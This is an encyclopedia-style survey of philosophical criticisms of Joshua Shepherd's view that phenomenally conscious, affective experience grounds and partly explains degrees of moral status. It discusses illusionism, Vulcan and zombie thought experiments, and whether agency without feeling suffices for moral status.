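# Criticisms of Joshua Shepherd's consciousness-based account of moral status

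## What Shepherd's account claims

In *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), Joshua Shepherd argues that the value in a mental life lies in conscious experience that involves feeling, and that this value helps explain how much a being matters morally. He wrote the book with hard cases in mind, such as a woman who is barely conscious after a skiing accident and a robot that asks its testers whether they mean to turn it off. Some critics of views like his doubt that consciousness exists, or that it matters in the way his account requires. Others hold that agency can ground moral status without consciousness, or ask how anyone could compare experiences across very different minds, or even detect them.

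Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, which a being has when there is something it is like to be that being. A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because of what others want or need. If a neighbour holds a statue sacred, you ought not to smash it, but you owe that to the neighbour, not the statue. Non-derivative value is value a thing has in its own right. In Shepherd's example, the taste of fried okra is good in itself, while the fryer is good only as a means to that taste.

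Two imaginary creatures also appear throughout the debate. A zombie functions like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness. A Vulcan, named after the unemotional people of *Star Trek*, is conscious and has goals but never feels anything good or bad.

Much of the literature on moral status takes healthy adult humans as the model case and then looks for the feature that gives them moral status. Philosophers have proposed self-consciousness, agency, the capacity to suffer, the ability to take part in a child-rearing relationship, and the genetic basis for moral agency. Shepherd calls this approach pernicious. It has produced little agreement, and the assumption that adult humans are the model case is mostly undefended. If that assumption is wrong, the search may be misdirected. In a later book chapter, *The moral status of conscious subjects*, he calls this the "members-first" approach and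 contrasts it with his own "value-first" approach, in which we first ask what is valuable in the lives of beings that might have moral status and only then ask what we owe them.

Shepherd's value-first method still relies on intuitions, but they are about what is good rather than who matters, and he acknowledges this. He follows John Stuart Mill in thinking that nobody can prove a thing good in itself, so he offers cases and hopes the reader sees the value in them. If a reader doesn't see it, Shepherd can't point to a mistake the reader has made.

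### The argument in five steps

Shepherd does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this.

1. Some mental events are phenomenally conscious.
2. A mental life contains non-derivative value if and only if it contains affective evaluative experience.
3. A being has moral status if and only if it bears non-derivative value.
4. How much value is open to a being depends on its evaluative space, which is its whole range of capacities for evaluating things in experience.
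5. So consciousness partly explains degrees of moral status.

"Value" here includes disvalue, so agony counts as much as joy. Affective experience is experience that feels good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, boredom or grief.

Premise 2 combines two claims. The Affective-Evaluative Claim is about single conscious experiences. An experience has some non-derivative value if and only if it has "evaluative phenomenal properties that essentially contain affective phenomenal properties", where phenomenal properties are the features that make up what an experience is like. The Strong Evaluative Claim extends this to a whole mental life, including its unconscious parts. Shepherd requires affective properties to exclude evaluations made without feeling, such as when a drinker consciously judges that a beer is flat but feels nothing about it.

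Premise 3 is closer to a proposal about what "moral status" should mean than to a discovery. Shepherd adds that our reasons for treating a being in a certain way depend on how it bears value as well as how much. Premise 2 is about experiences and premise 3 is about beings, so the argument needs a step connecting them. Someone could think that pain is bad and that the creature in pain is merely its container. Shepherd responds in an endnote that talk of an experience bearing value is shorthand for talk of a subject bearing it. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) explain the step a little more, saying that a subject that can enter valuable states merits certain treatment because it has that capacity. They call this plausible but don't argue for it further.

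The conclusion, step 5, requires only half of premise 2, the claim that feeling is enough for value. If that claim is true, then beings that feel have moral status, and their capacity for feeling helps explain how much. The argument doesn't need the other half, the claim that nothing else in a mental life has value of its own, which is also the half that most critics dislike.

### The case for premise 2

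Koharu is an expert wine taster with flat affect. She can still tell an exquisite wine from a poor one and describe either accurately, but she neither likes nor dislikes the taste. Shepherd holds that her experience, which involves evaluation but no feeling, is neither good nor bad. Saanvi, a tourist who knows little about art, wanders into a dim room of Rothko paintings at Tate Modern and finds herself weeping at a dark red rectangle. Although she makes no explicit judgement about it, Shepherd holds that her experience is highly valuable.

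Saanvi's case is easy to accept, but Koharu's is harder because the reader knows what she used to have, and going from something wonderful to something only slightly good would also strike us as a loss. Shepherd cites Roger Crisp, who reaches a similar verdict about someone who appreciates Jane Austen's syntax without enjoying it. But Crisp is a hedonist, so we would expect him to reach that verdict.

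Shepherd later borrowed a cleaner case from the philosopher Andrew Lee. It compares two worlds, each containing only one creature. One creature experiences only slight brightness, and the other is not conscious at all. Shepherd shares the intuition that the first world is no more valuable than the second. Neither creature has lost anything, so the case avoids the problem with Koharu. But the creature is so simple that we may not learn much from it about richer minds. Someone can deny that slight brightness adds value and still hesitate to say the same about the experience of a Vulcan with plans and a detailed view of the world. Shepherd resists that further conclusion in a 2024 paper.

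None of these cases involves unconscious mental life, which also has no value according to the Strong Evaluative Claim. To address it, Shepherd uses Connie Rosati's example of a world full of beauty in which the one person able to appreciate it, Beauty, is endlessly asleep. Rosati argues that if being near beautiful things were enough to put good in her life, we would have reason to redecorate the rooms of the permanently comatose. Now suppose Beauty wakes and sees what is around her, but doesn't care. Donald Regan, following G. E. Moore, would say that the value lies in a subject's appreciative engagement with a worthy object, and that pleasure is only a sign of the right sort of engagement. Shepherd answers that good occurs in Beauty's life only when she has experiences with feeling in them, so it is missing both while she sleeps and while she is indifferent.

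A sleeper is a poor test of whether there can be value without consciousness, though, because she also doesn't act, plan or respond to anything around her. In his talk at the University of Oxford, Shepherd said that Rosati's case did not quite answer his question, and he replaced the sleeper with a zombie Beauty who wakes up with no experience of her world. He thought her life had no value either, but said so "without a ton of confidence". The book had avoided relying on zombies, unlike Charles Siewert's earlier thought experiment about losing all consciousness while keeping its other benefits. But the Strong Evaluative Claim seems to need them, or something very like them.

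The verdict on Beauty rests on an idea Shepherd calls presence. He claims that conscious events, and only those, are present to a subject's mind in a special way, and he says he looked for counterexamples and found none. An unconscious fear might be very useful to an animal by steering it away from danger, but it is not present to the animal as a felt fear is. Shepherd thinks a mental event must be present to its subject to have value of its own.

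Shepherd says that what an experience is like is part of what makes it present, so a critic who doubts that phenomenal consciousness matters will see the appeal to presence as the same claim in different words. Presence also doesn't distinguish affective experiences from neutral ones, because even an experience of slight brightness is present to the creature that has it. Shepherd therefore needs presence to rule out what is unconscious and affect to rule out what is conscious but neutral.

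Premise 2 could also be true but matter little, if the value in question were tiny. Moore thought something like this. In his view, an emotion has little or no value by itself but becomes valuable as part of a whole that includes a fitting object. Shepherd responds by imagining a parent on business in France who hears of a child's death, wrongly believes the child is theirs, and has no way to find out the truth for days. The grief has no fitting object, yet those days are still among the worst of the parent's life. That seems right, and it is his best case against Moore. His discussion of a cruel man who delights in the struggles of the poor is less convincing. Shepherd suggests that we recoil partly because the man degrades something precious, much as we recoil when someone desecrates a work of art, but we can loathe the man's joy without thinking there was anything precious in it.

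### Against simple hedonism

Shepherd calls the value within conscious experience "phenomenal value", and he thinks pleasantness is only part of it. He spends several chapters distinguishing his account from hedonism, which it resembles. He argues against the view that an experience has more value the more positive it is, and less value the more negative it is.

Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. Intensity is a reasonable measure of how bad a stubbed toe is, but listening to a Debussy étude may be better than smoking the day's first cigarette, even though the cigarette is more intense. Nor would watching the birth of one's child be better if it went on indefinitely. Crisp, who gives the cigarette example, replaces Bentham's measures with enjoyableness, a single property that comes in degrees and that very different experiences can share. Shepherd considers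 this progress but doubts that one property can cover all the ways in which experiences are good.

His alternative starts from what he calls thick experiences, in which feelings join with sights, memories and thoughts to form one experience. A thick experience gets its value from everything that makes it the experience it is. If a neurological disorder gave someone the bad feelings of grief with no awareness of any loss, Shepherd says, that would be bad, but far less bad than grieving for a person one loved. When someone chews a betel nut for the first time, the sensation might even be unpleasant, and the value lies in the novelty. His longest example is Uriah Kriegel's description of about five hours of freedom after leaving prison, which included bliss and calm but also a change in where his eyes came to rest, some forty to sixty yards ahead. Shepherd thinks it borders on absurd to leave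 the overall shape of such an experience out of the explanation of its value.

A hedonist could reply that knowing who has died matters because it makes grief hurt more, and that a new sensation is good because novelty is enjoyable. The disorder case does not rule this out, since it's hard to be confident that the hurt would stay the same without the knowledge. Shepherd claims only that hedonism is incomplete. In the later chapter he adds that a feature with no feeling in it has no value on its own but can contribute to the value of an experience that does contain feeling. This resembles Moore's view that a whole can be worth more than its parts, except that Shepherd's wholes are entirely within experience.

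This affects how we compare moral status. The book opens with Mrs. Ruffles, an old golden retriever, whining at a window while a sick man is on the couch inside. If pleasantness were the only measure, comparing the two would mean adding up the pleasantness of each one's experiences, which would be difficult. If shape also counts, there may be no single scale for comparing them, which is why premise 4 refers to evaluative spaces.

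### What the book leaves open

Shepherd says he is not treating evaluative experience as the only thing with non-derivative value. He allows that ecosystems, rivers and works of art might have moral status, and that conscious subjects might have value that does not depend on their consciousness. In the talk, he said he did not want to argue with friends who believe wilderness has value of its own. According to the book's abstract, the value of consciousness "influences and partially explains" a being's degree of moral status, "without fully determining it".

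So premise 3 does not by itself make consciousness necessary for moral status. Showing that a forest matters for its own sake, or that an unconscious being matters for reasons outside its mental life, would not refute the book. Criticisms of the thesis that only conscious beings can have moral status apply to a stronger view than this one.

An argument from agency can still directly challenge Shepherd's account if it targets premise 2. Intentions, plans and reasoning are clearly part of a mental life, and the Strong Evaluative Claim denies that they have any value of their own without feeling. Shepherd also says that practical reasoning could not be sufficient for moral status and that intelligence is only derivatively valuable. If a zombie matters because of what goes on in its mind, premise 2 is false.

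Discussion of the book has come mainly from philosophers working on the value of consciousness. In *The Value of Consciousness*, a 2019 survey in the journal *Analysis*, Kriegel calls the account "particularly developed" and reads it as a theory of what makes a life good for the one who lives it. (This description is only loosely accurate, since Shepherd says he is not offering a theory of well-being.) Kriegel objects to the evaluative part of premise 2. Yearning feels bad but evaluates its object as good, and a life with a lot of yearning is, other things being equal, a worse life. The feeling therefore seems to determine whether yearning makes a life better or worse, and the evaluation seems to make no difference. But the Affective-Evaluative Claim concerns whether an experience has any value, and does not say that a favourable evaluation makes the experience good. Kriegel does show that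 Shepherd offers no rule for combining feeling and evaluation.

Kriegel has another argument that poses a stronger challenge, although he does not direct it at Shepherd. He thinks most of us would rather live on with considerably more frustration and pain than pleasure than become zombies overnight. He infers that we value being conscious as such, whatever it feels like. If he is right, feeling is not necessary for value and premise 2 fails. Shepherd, unlike a simple hedonist, can answer that an unpleasant life may still be full of experiences whose shape makes them worth having.

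Neil Levy disagrees with Shepherd more deeply. In a chapter they wrote together, they report that they are "of two minds" about whether phenomenal consciousness is what gives a being a serious interest in staying alive. Levy thinks that having information available for reasoning and planning is what counts. Shepherd has since moved somewhat away from his book's position. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen lists Shepherd's 2024 paper among those that dissent from the view that moral standing requires consciousness.

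## Doubts that phenomenal consciousness exists or matters

Some philosophers dispute premise 1, that some mental events are phenomenally conscious, though few other people would. Others accept that experience exists but question how much value it adds to a mind that already perceives, wants and plans.

### How much experience adds

In 1998 Charles Siewert asked readers to choose between the conscious life they expect to have and a "phenol-ectomy", which would permanently remove their capacity for experience but leave them every other benefit they thought experience brought. They would still want things, fear things and judge that brie is better than cheddar, but there would be nothing it is like to do so. Readers are to ignore any risk of the procedure going wrong. Siewert concludes that anyone who would still rather keep at least some experience values it for its own sake. He expects most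 people to keep it without hesitation, and Shepherd thinks a fairly strong majority would.

Neil Levy replied in 2014 that the loss is hard to assess, given how much the unconscious twin keeps. The twin responds to colour and timbre, so he has some kind of grasp of them, and it is far from obvious that he misses out on art. Levy makes similar arguments about satisfied desires, valuing things, and pleasure and pain. Siewert had compared the loss to seeing only in black and white, but someone who loses colour vision can no longer tell red from green, and the twin can. Levy grants that experience may have some value, but he worries that when we recoil from the procedure, we may be imagining the loss of seeing, enjoying and caring, which the procedure is supposed to leave intact.

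Shepherd takes this as a request for more theory. Siewert had listed many valuable experiences, from sex to working out a maths problem, without explaining which of their features makes them valuable. It can't be just that there is something it is like to have them, since that is as true of agony as of joy. Shepherd therefore looks for narrower properties and arrives at evaluation that involves feeling. He adds that his account does not appeal to zombies, so a reader who finds them inconceivable can still accept it.

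That answers only part of Levy's objection. It specifies which experiences are supposed to have the value, but Levy can still ask about each of them what he asked about experience in general. Saanvi's functional twin also stops in front of the dark red rectangle and weeps. Comparing Saanvi with Koharu doesn't help, because Koharu's flat affect presumably changes what she seeks out and lingers over as well as how the wine feels to her. To show that the feeling itself matters, Shepherd needs a case in which the feeling changes but the function stays the same, which is the kind of case he hoped to avoid.

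In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, François Kammerer imagines three people. Piotr wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak, but by morning he has forgotten it and it has no lasting effects. Natasha wakes every night to an hour of bliss. Andrei feels exactly what Natasha feels, but his physical and functional state is exactly the same as Piotr's. If function were all that mattered, Andrei would be as badly off as Piotr. Kammerer finds that intuitively unacceptable, though he does not claim that the intuition is correct.

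Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, reverses the test by isolating the feel of Piotr's pain, which requires taking away every reaction that normally comes with it. Piotr is then not tense, his attention is free, he has no desire for relief, and he doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the feel. Andrei's case has a similar problem. It is persuasive as long as we picture a happy man, but functionally Andrei is desperate for the hour to end, and it is hard to picture a man in bliss who is desperate for it to stop. Levy's verdict, "very hard to judge", seems right about both cases.

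Levy later put his own view more positively. In their joint chapter, he and Shepherd report his suggestion that states carrying information could do much of what we credit to experience, including responding to the beauty of art and having a sense that our desires are satisfied. On this view, phenomenal consciousness may still give a being an interest in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. This concedes a good deal, because if avoiding unpleasant experience is a real interest, then feeling is enough for some value, and step 5 of Shepherd's argument needs only that from premise 2. But a dog and a person might owe a similar, modest part of their moral status to feeling and the rest to something else, in which case consciousness would explain little of the difference in their status.

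### Illusionism

Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and only seems to. Frankish, who defends the view, says that illusionists reject the idea that experience has an irreducibly subjective side, which only the subject can know and which no account of what the brain does could capture. In his version, the brain monitors its own reactions to things and builds a simplified model of them, which convinces us that pain has a simple inner quality distinct from everything pain does to us. Frankish borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison with a computer's graphical interface, whose icons are useful so long as nobody mistakes them for the machinery. The view is attractive because it requires an explanation only of why we believe in the inner quality, not of how a brain produces it.

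Galen Strawson, a fierce critic of illusionism, says that if it is true, no one has ever caused anyone pain. Frankish thinks this misreads him. He compares his position to that of Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures. Frankish accepts that he is in pain if someone punches him on the nose, and he takes the dispute to be about what sort of state pain is.

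Kammerer is also an illusionist, but he thinks illusionism creates a serious problem for ethics. His argument concerns consciousness-based views in general. He cites an earlier paper of Shepherd's as one example and does not discuss the book. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Nothing has phenomenal properties.
2. Some familiar phenomenal properties, such as the feel of pain, would have value in themselves if anything had them.
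3. If nothing else has value in itself, then nothing in the world is good or bad.
4. If something else does have value in itself, pain may still be bad, but it is less bad than it would be if it had the feel we take it to have.

An illusionist can reject premise 4 only by supposing that something else about pain already makes it exactly as bad as the feel would have made it, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence". An illusionist can instead reject premise 2, but then has to explain away the intuition about Piotr. Kammerer thinks illusionists have to choose which uncomfortable consequence to accept, but he does not offer this as a refutation of illusionism.

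If illusionists are right that nobody is phenomenally conscious, Shepherd's Strong Evaluative Claim implies that nobody's mental life contains any value. But the claim covers only mental lives, and Shepherd leaves open whether rivers and works of art matter for their own sake. His account and illusionism together therefore allow that a river matters and a child's pain does not, which is arguably harder to believe than that nothing matters.

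Shepherd thinks he can stay out of this dispute because, as he says in chapter 7, the value of consciousness is consistent with any position on its metaphysics. He quotes Dennett's prediction that once science had explained consciousness, there would still be beauty and more room than ever for awe. This is reasonable for views on which consciousness is physical, since if the feel of pain is a brain process, it still exists and can still be bad. But Shepherd requires presence for value, and presence depends on what-it-is-likeness. If nothing has that, nothing is present to anyone. Quoting Dennett is also awkward for Shepherd, since Frankish lists Dennett's work among the defences of broadly illusionist positions.

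Shepherd can be read more generously. He introduces consciousness by pointing to what you regain when you wake from dreamless sleep, which doesn't commit him to an irreducibly subjective quality, and Frankish accepts picking it out this way. A problem for this reading is that Shepherd also assumes, following what he calls custom, that unconscious processes could do many or all of the jobs that conscious ones do. He also imagines robot childminders who ask not to be turned off for the evening, and he thinks their owners are right to wonder whether they are conscious. For Frankish, someone who knew everything the robots do, both internally and in their outward behaviour, would have no further question to ask about whether they are conscious.

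### Whether introspection supports the value of consciousness

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), extends the attack to materialists who do believe in consciousness. He assumes that the mind is wholly material. Our feelings do not seem material when we attend to them, so either they do not exist or they are not what they seem. We are surer that pain is bad than we are of almost any other moral judgement, because we have attended to our own pain. Other moral convictions have proved wrong, such as the view of most ancient Greeks that slavery was acceptable. Kammerer argues that if introspection is mistaken about what pain is, we should trust it less about whether pain is bad. Pain may still be bad, but our belief that it is would no longer be especially secure.

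Shepherd is exposed to this argument because he relies on readers seeing the value in his cases.

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), replies that introspection is reliable about many things, such as whether you are in pain or seeing a red tomato, but goes wrong when it makes experience seem non-physical. The judgement that pain is bad is neutral on whether experience is physical, since a physical state can be bad. Dung also points to support from outside introspection for the claim that conscious states have value. For instance, their value would explain why we ought to anaesthetise patients before surgery.

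Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers that a claim to near-certainty is easier to undermine than Dung allows. Similarly, finding one more error in the Bible undermines the belief that it is infallible, but not the belief that it contains some historical truth. He also objects that Dung defends only "weak sentientism", which requires that consciousness sometimes contributes to value in its own right, and not the stronger claim Kammerer disputes, that conscious states matter in a way that the most similar unconscious states do not. Being a human male contributes to a man's having rights, he says, but maleness has no distinctive importance because a woman has the same rights.

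Dung seems to me to be the wrong person to convict of overconfidence, 

since he claims so little for introspection, and a mistake about what pain is made of gives us little reason to doubt that it is bad. But introspection could never have supported the comparison that Kammerer has in mind. Nobody can attend to an unconscious pain and notice that it is less bad than a conscious one. The Strong Evaluative Claim makes a comparison of just this kind, between conscious and unconscious mental life, so it has to rest on cases like the zombie Beauty, about which Shepherd himself was unsure. Dung's defence helps with step 5 and does little for the Strong Evaluative Claim.

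### Restating the account in functional terms

Shepherd could also accept illusionism and change what he means by feeling. A mental life would then contain value when it contains states that do what pain, grief and delight do. *Defending Sentientism* gives some support to this move. It holds that illusionism threatens only views that tie moral status to phenomenal properties in the narrow sense, and it cites Dung's earlier argument that the real states we mistake for phenomenal ones could take their place.

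Frankish says that on such a view, pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts, creates an overwhelming desire for relief, and leaves us anxious and helpless. He uses this to answer Kammerer. To imagine Piotr's nights, Frankish recalls the worst pain he has ever had and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a functional state, and the added thought makes it no worse. It is then no coincidence that Piotr and his zombie twin are equally badly off.

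Much of Shepherd's book would still hold after the change. Saanvi is moved and Koharu is not, however we understand being moved, and a thick experience can still get its value from how its parts fit together. But the contrast between conscious and unconscious mental life would be weaker. An unconscious fear that steers an animal away from danger does some of what a felt fear does, so it should have some of the same disvalue. Kammerer raises a related difficulty about anaesthesia. We care very little about pain processing that never reaches a patient's awareness, but if pain is bad because it frustrates a desire or because the subject dislikes it, unconscious pain processing may be bad for the same reason.

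Shepherd would also have to give up his tentative verdict that the zombie Beauty's life has no value, at least if she delights in her world in the functional sense. If frustrated desire is what makes pain bad, it is no longer clear why feeling is needed, since a Vulcan's desires can be frustrated too. Under the restatement, Shepherd could still claim that feeling is enough for value, but he would lose his main reason for thinking that nothing else in a mental life has value.

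### Materialism and the moral line

In 2022, Jonathan Birch, writing about the moral status of animals, raised a further problem for materialists who believe in consciousness. Dung explains that the argument applies to "type-B" materialists, who hold that consciousness is physical even though nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts alone. On this view, our concept of consciousness contains little or no information about which physical property it refers to.

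Suppose that in humans consciousness always occurs with the broadcasting of information across the brain. It then also occurs with the neural activity that does the broadcasting, and the concept of consciousness fits both equally well. A robot that broadcasts information without a brain has the first property but not the second, and the same might be true of a bird, which has no cortex. No fact settles which of the two properties counts as consciousness, so more research wouldn't help. Someone would have to decide how to use the word, and that seems a poor basis for deciding whether we may hurt the bird. Birch looked for rules for treating such animals but, according to Dung, found none satisfactory. Each rule would wrongly have us treat an animal of indeterminate status the same as one that clearly has moral status, or the same as one that clearly lacks it.

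Dung replies that ethics is full of borderline cases. Perhaps you ought to give ten dollars a month to charity and have no duty to give a million, but no single cent marks the boundary. Rival grounds of moral status, such as preferences or rationality, have borderline cases too. He also suggests that materialists can reject the type-B view and hold that our ordinary beliefs about what consciousness does suffice to pick out one property. Kammerer answers that those beliefs conflict. Many people deny that a nation organised to mimic a brain would be conscious, which favours the neural property. But many also think that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon duplicates would stay conscious, which favours the functional one.

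Kammerer's argument is stronger than Dung's. Dung's charity example concerns a borderline case, whereas the robot could be a perfect example of broadcasting and have none of the neural activity. Shepherd's account leaves room for degrees of moral status, but this doesn't help, because there is no answer to whether anything is present to the robot, which is different from its being slightly conscious. Frankish welcomes the loss of a sharp line, since sharp breaks are rare in biology, and he thinks we should ask how to care about a creature instead of whether to care about it.

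Step 5 doesn't need a sharp line, because a human in pain is conscious on either reading. But the Strong Evaluative Claim doesn't settle the disputed cases unless Shepherd takes a side in the metaphysics he hoped to avoid. The number of disputed cases depends on which properties are candidates. A dog has a cortex, so if its brain also broadcasts information as ours does, it counts as conscious on both of Birch's readings. But Kammerer adds narrower candidates, such as broadcasting that reaches a language system, which make even Mrs. Ruffles a disputed case.

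## Whether agency is enough for moral status

Premise 2 ties all the value in a mental life to feeling. We can test it by imagining a being that thinks and plans much as a human does but has no feelings, and asking whether it matters morally. If it does, we can ask the same about a being that also lacks consciousness.

Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, works through both steps and distinguishes three possible conclusions. Valence sentientism holds that moral significance requires affective experience. Broad sentientism requires phenomenal consciousness but not affective experience, and non-necessitarianism allows a being to matter morally without being conscious. (David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls the first view "affective sentientism" and the second "consciousness sentientism".) Moral significance can mean well-being, moral status or the value of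 mental states. Shepherd's book defended valence sentientism about the value of mental states.

### Taking away feeling

If you must choose whether a runaway trolley kills one ordinary human or five Vulcans, Chalmers thinks you should save the Vulcans. He also says that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be "monstrous". He would not want to become a Vulcan, because its experience is so impoverished, but he thinks killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human and far worse than killing a chicken.

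Chalmers supports these intuitions with an argument about people who feel very little. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good feelings. We can imagine someone like her whose good feelings are as faint as her bad ones. If this person matters about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why the small step from her to a Vulcan should make a huge moral difference. If this person matters much less, presumably so do real people with a narrow range of feeling, which Chalmers thinks is obviously false.

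This is awkward for the advice in Shepherd's book to compare evaluative spaces when we have to choose whom to kill. Shepherd does mention that many people think everyone above some threshold has full moral status. A threshold could protect people with faint feelings, but then moral status would drop sharply somewhere below them, and Chalmers finds sharp drops hard to believe. But Chalmers has a similar problem, because he is attracted to the view that conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full moral status. On that view, if we gave a zombie one faint conscious thought a day, it would go from not mattering at all to mattering as much as we do.

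David DeGrazia reaches the opposite verdict about a very similar being. He imagines angels who are conscious but feel nothing, and who aim to do certain things only because they are right. DeGrazia thinks that if a being doesn't care emotionally whether its aims succeed, it has nothing at stake, and so it has no interests for us to consider. Shepherd is drawn to this view, because an angel might be like a supercomputer that solves moral problems, which we needn't worry about turning off. But he is also drawn to Chalmers's verdict.

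Chalmers answers that Vulcans do value things. For example, they judge that advancing science is important and organise their lives around it. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and think that each can occur without the other. Declan Smithies, who defends valence sentientism, uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it or expect any good to come of it. The urge gives him no good reason to turn them on, and Smithies thinks this is because he lacks feeling. But the man also doesn't believe that turning on radios is worthwhile. Mogensen and Chalmers both think such a belief could make sense of an action, and a Vulcan scientist does believe that advancing science is worthwhile.

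That seems right about reasons for action, but it doesn't settle the dispute with DeGrazia, because his angels also believe that what they do is worthwhile. When a Vulcan's experiment fails, something it judged important has not happened, and the question is whether that is bad for the Vulcan or only for science.

Shepherd has come to doubt premise 2 for a simpler reason. In the 2024 paper he suggests that a few experiences might be valuable even without any good or bad feeling, such as a sense of selflessness during intense meditation, the experience of executing an action perfectly, and some strange effects of hallucinogens. He says these may be enough to refute valence sentientism. They would also be direct counterexamples to premise 2. But such experiences are rare, and he doubts that they could explain why a Vulcan would matter as much as a human.

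### What a Vulcan still has

If a Vulcan matters that much, a broad sentientist has to explain why without giving the same status to a creature that experiences only slight brightness. One answer is that a Vulcan's conscious life is much richer. Shepherd objects that if neutral experiences have no value individually, it is unclear how many of them together could have any. He imagines lab-grown brain tissue, with something like a visual cortex and simple eyes, that has a stream of vivid and varied visual experiences. The tissue might be interesting in the way a work of art is, but it seems to have no more interests than a plant. Shepherd's own account of thick experiences allows a whole to be worth more than its parts, so he can't reject the appeal to richness without further argument. Still, the example suggests that richness alone is not enough.

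Jonathan Birch proposes that a Vulcan has interests because it reflectively endorses its goals, and that its moral status is higher because it consciously registers whether those goals are succeeding. Shepherd asks why the registration has to be conscious. There is nothing valuable about registering that the sun is setting, and a zombie can register that its plans have failed. This is a good objection to anyone who uses Birch's proposal to show that consciousness is necessary for moral status, but Birch may not want to show that. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* he leaves open whether non-conscious beings can have moral status, and he describes conscious registration as raising a being's moral status. Someone who denies that consciousness is necessary for moral status could accept Birch's proposal.

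Shepherd thinks the best explanation available to broad sentientists is acquaintance, a kind of direct contact with things that many philosophers think only consciousness provides. It is close to what his book called presence. Acquaintance with just anything, such as his example of a slight breeze on his arm, doesn't seem valuable, but acquaintance with valuable things might be. It is hard, though, to find enough valuable things for a Vulcan to be acquainted with. On one test, you are acquainted with something only if you cannot doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. Your own headache passes, but a sunset or a friend's kindness does not, since you might be dreaming. This leaves a Vulcan acquainted only with itself, perhaps some moral truths, and the rare neutral experiences on Shepherd's list, which is not much to support a status equal to ours.

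### Taking away consciousness

If moral status depends on contact with valuable things, acquaintance is only one form of that contact. We also learn what is valuable through testimony, inference and imagination. Shepherd thinks a zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and could plan its life accordingly. He is "very tempted" to say that such a being deserves the chance to carry out its plans.

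Smithies would deny that a zombie knows anything. He holds that beliefs must be open to critical reflection, which requires introspection, which requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that a system without consciousness could monitor its own states in the way introspection does. He adds that humans have unconscious beliefs and intentions that guide their reasoning and action.

Someone might object that hearing that a painting is beautiful is a poor substitute for seeing it. For us it is, but what we miss seems to be mostly the enjoyment, which a Vulcan misses even in front of the painting. Chalmers instead suggests that things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being, so friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires can have value only for such a being. He calls this speculative, and it comes close to restating broad sentientism. Mogensen worries that such views resemble a prejudice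 against the unconscious, because they treat interfering with a plan as wrong if the planner is conscious and as nothing if it isn't. Whether this is a prejudice depends on whether consciousness is a relevant difference, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Agency might also explain why a Vulcan matters, whatever it is in contact with. Shelly Kagan imagines an Earth scientist who is about to dissect a captured robot child when its mother begs for its life. Neither robot is conscious. Kagan has "no doubt whatsoever" that killing the child would be wrong, because the robots are agents with plans and ambitions. Uriah Kriegel replies that you would have to be seriously confused to think you were harming "a collection of metal plates". He objects that Kagan's description relies on words such as "desperately" and "angry", which suggest experience. That is fair, but "metal plates" is loaded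 too, just as calling a human a collection of cells would make them sound less like a victim.

Luke Roelofs tries to give agency a central role while still requiring consciousness. The argument has three premises.

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The sort of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness.

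Roelofs concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it, a criterion that includes Vulcans and excludes zombies. Shepherd sees no reason to accept the claim about motivation, since a zombie's plans move it to act just as ours do. Roelofs says that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they don't feel. In response, Shepherd imagines unconscious Vulcans, who share ordinary Vulcans' goals and values but don't falsely believe they have feelings. They would ask us to appreciate their plans, not their experiences, and he can't find a good reason to refuse them the empathy we would give a conscious Vulcan.

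An exact functional copy of a Vulcan would presumably still say that it was conscious, so Shepherd has to stipulate that his unconscious Vulcans don't make this false claim. With that stipulation, the case answers Roelofs's point about empathy, and Roelofs needs another argument against the view that motivation without consciousness is enough for interests. The case doesn't show that this view is correct.

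Chalmers offers a pair of intuitions here more than an argument. He thinks desires without feeling are enough for moral status in a conscious creature, but he doesn't have that intuition about a zombie. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. He is unsure whether one conscious chicken matters more than a whole planet of zombies, and in practice he would save the zombies in case he is wrong about them. Shepherd says that requiring consciousness as well as agency looks ad hoc without an explanation of why the two must go together. But Shepherd's own book relies on readers simply seeing the value in its cases, and by that standard Chalmers needs no further explanation.

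Shepherd says that zombies and Vulcans could deserve moral consideration even if their mental states have no value in themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. Strictly speaking, this is consistent with premise 2, because the value could belong to the agent and not to anything in its mental life. But premise 2 would then be much less informative about who matters, since a being could have moral status even though its mental life contained no value.

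### Whether the judgement is secure enough for policy

A year earlier, in *Non-human moral status* (*AJOB Neuroscience*), Shepherd had argued that the judgement that consciousness is necessary for moral status is too insecure to guide policy. One of his arguments appeals to illusionism. Another is that we usually reach this judgement by imagining a mind like ours without consciousness. We can introspect only our conscious states, so if unconscious states had value, we could not discover it by introspection. He thinks many of us look for value in unconscious states, find none, and wrongly conclude that they have none.

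He also argues that an unconscious being could have many of the things that make a life go well. Suppose you could clear a field for a mediocre music festival by exterminating some unconscious creatures. This may be permissible if they are about as simple as snails. But he leans towards protecting them if they raise their young, form relationships and carry out long-term plans, even though a view that makes consciousness necessary for moral status gives them no more protection than rocks. Shepherd also imagines an unconscious helper, like the "artificial friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, that desperately wants to complete a series of actions that will help certain people before its short life ends. He thinks it would be wrong to stop it arbitrarily.

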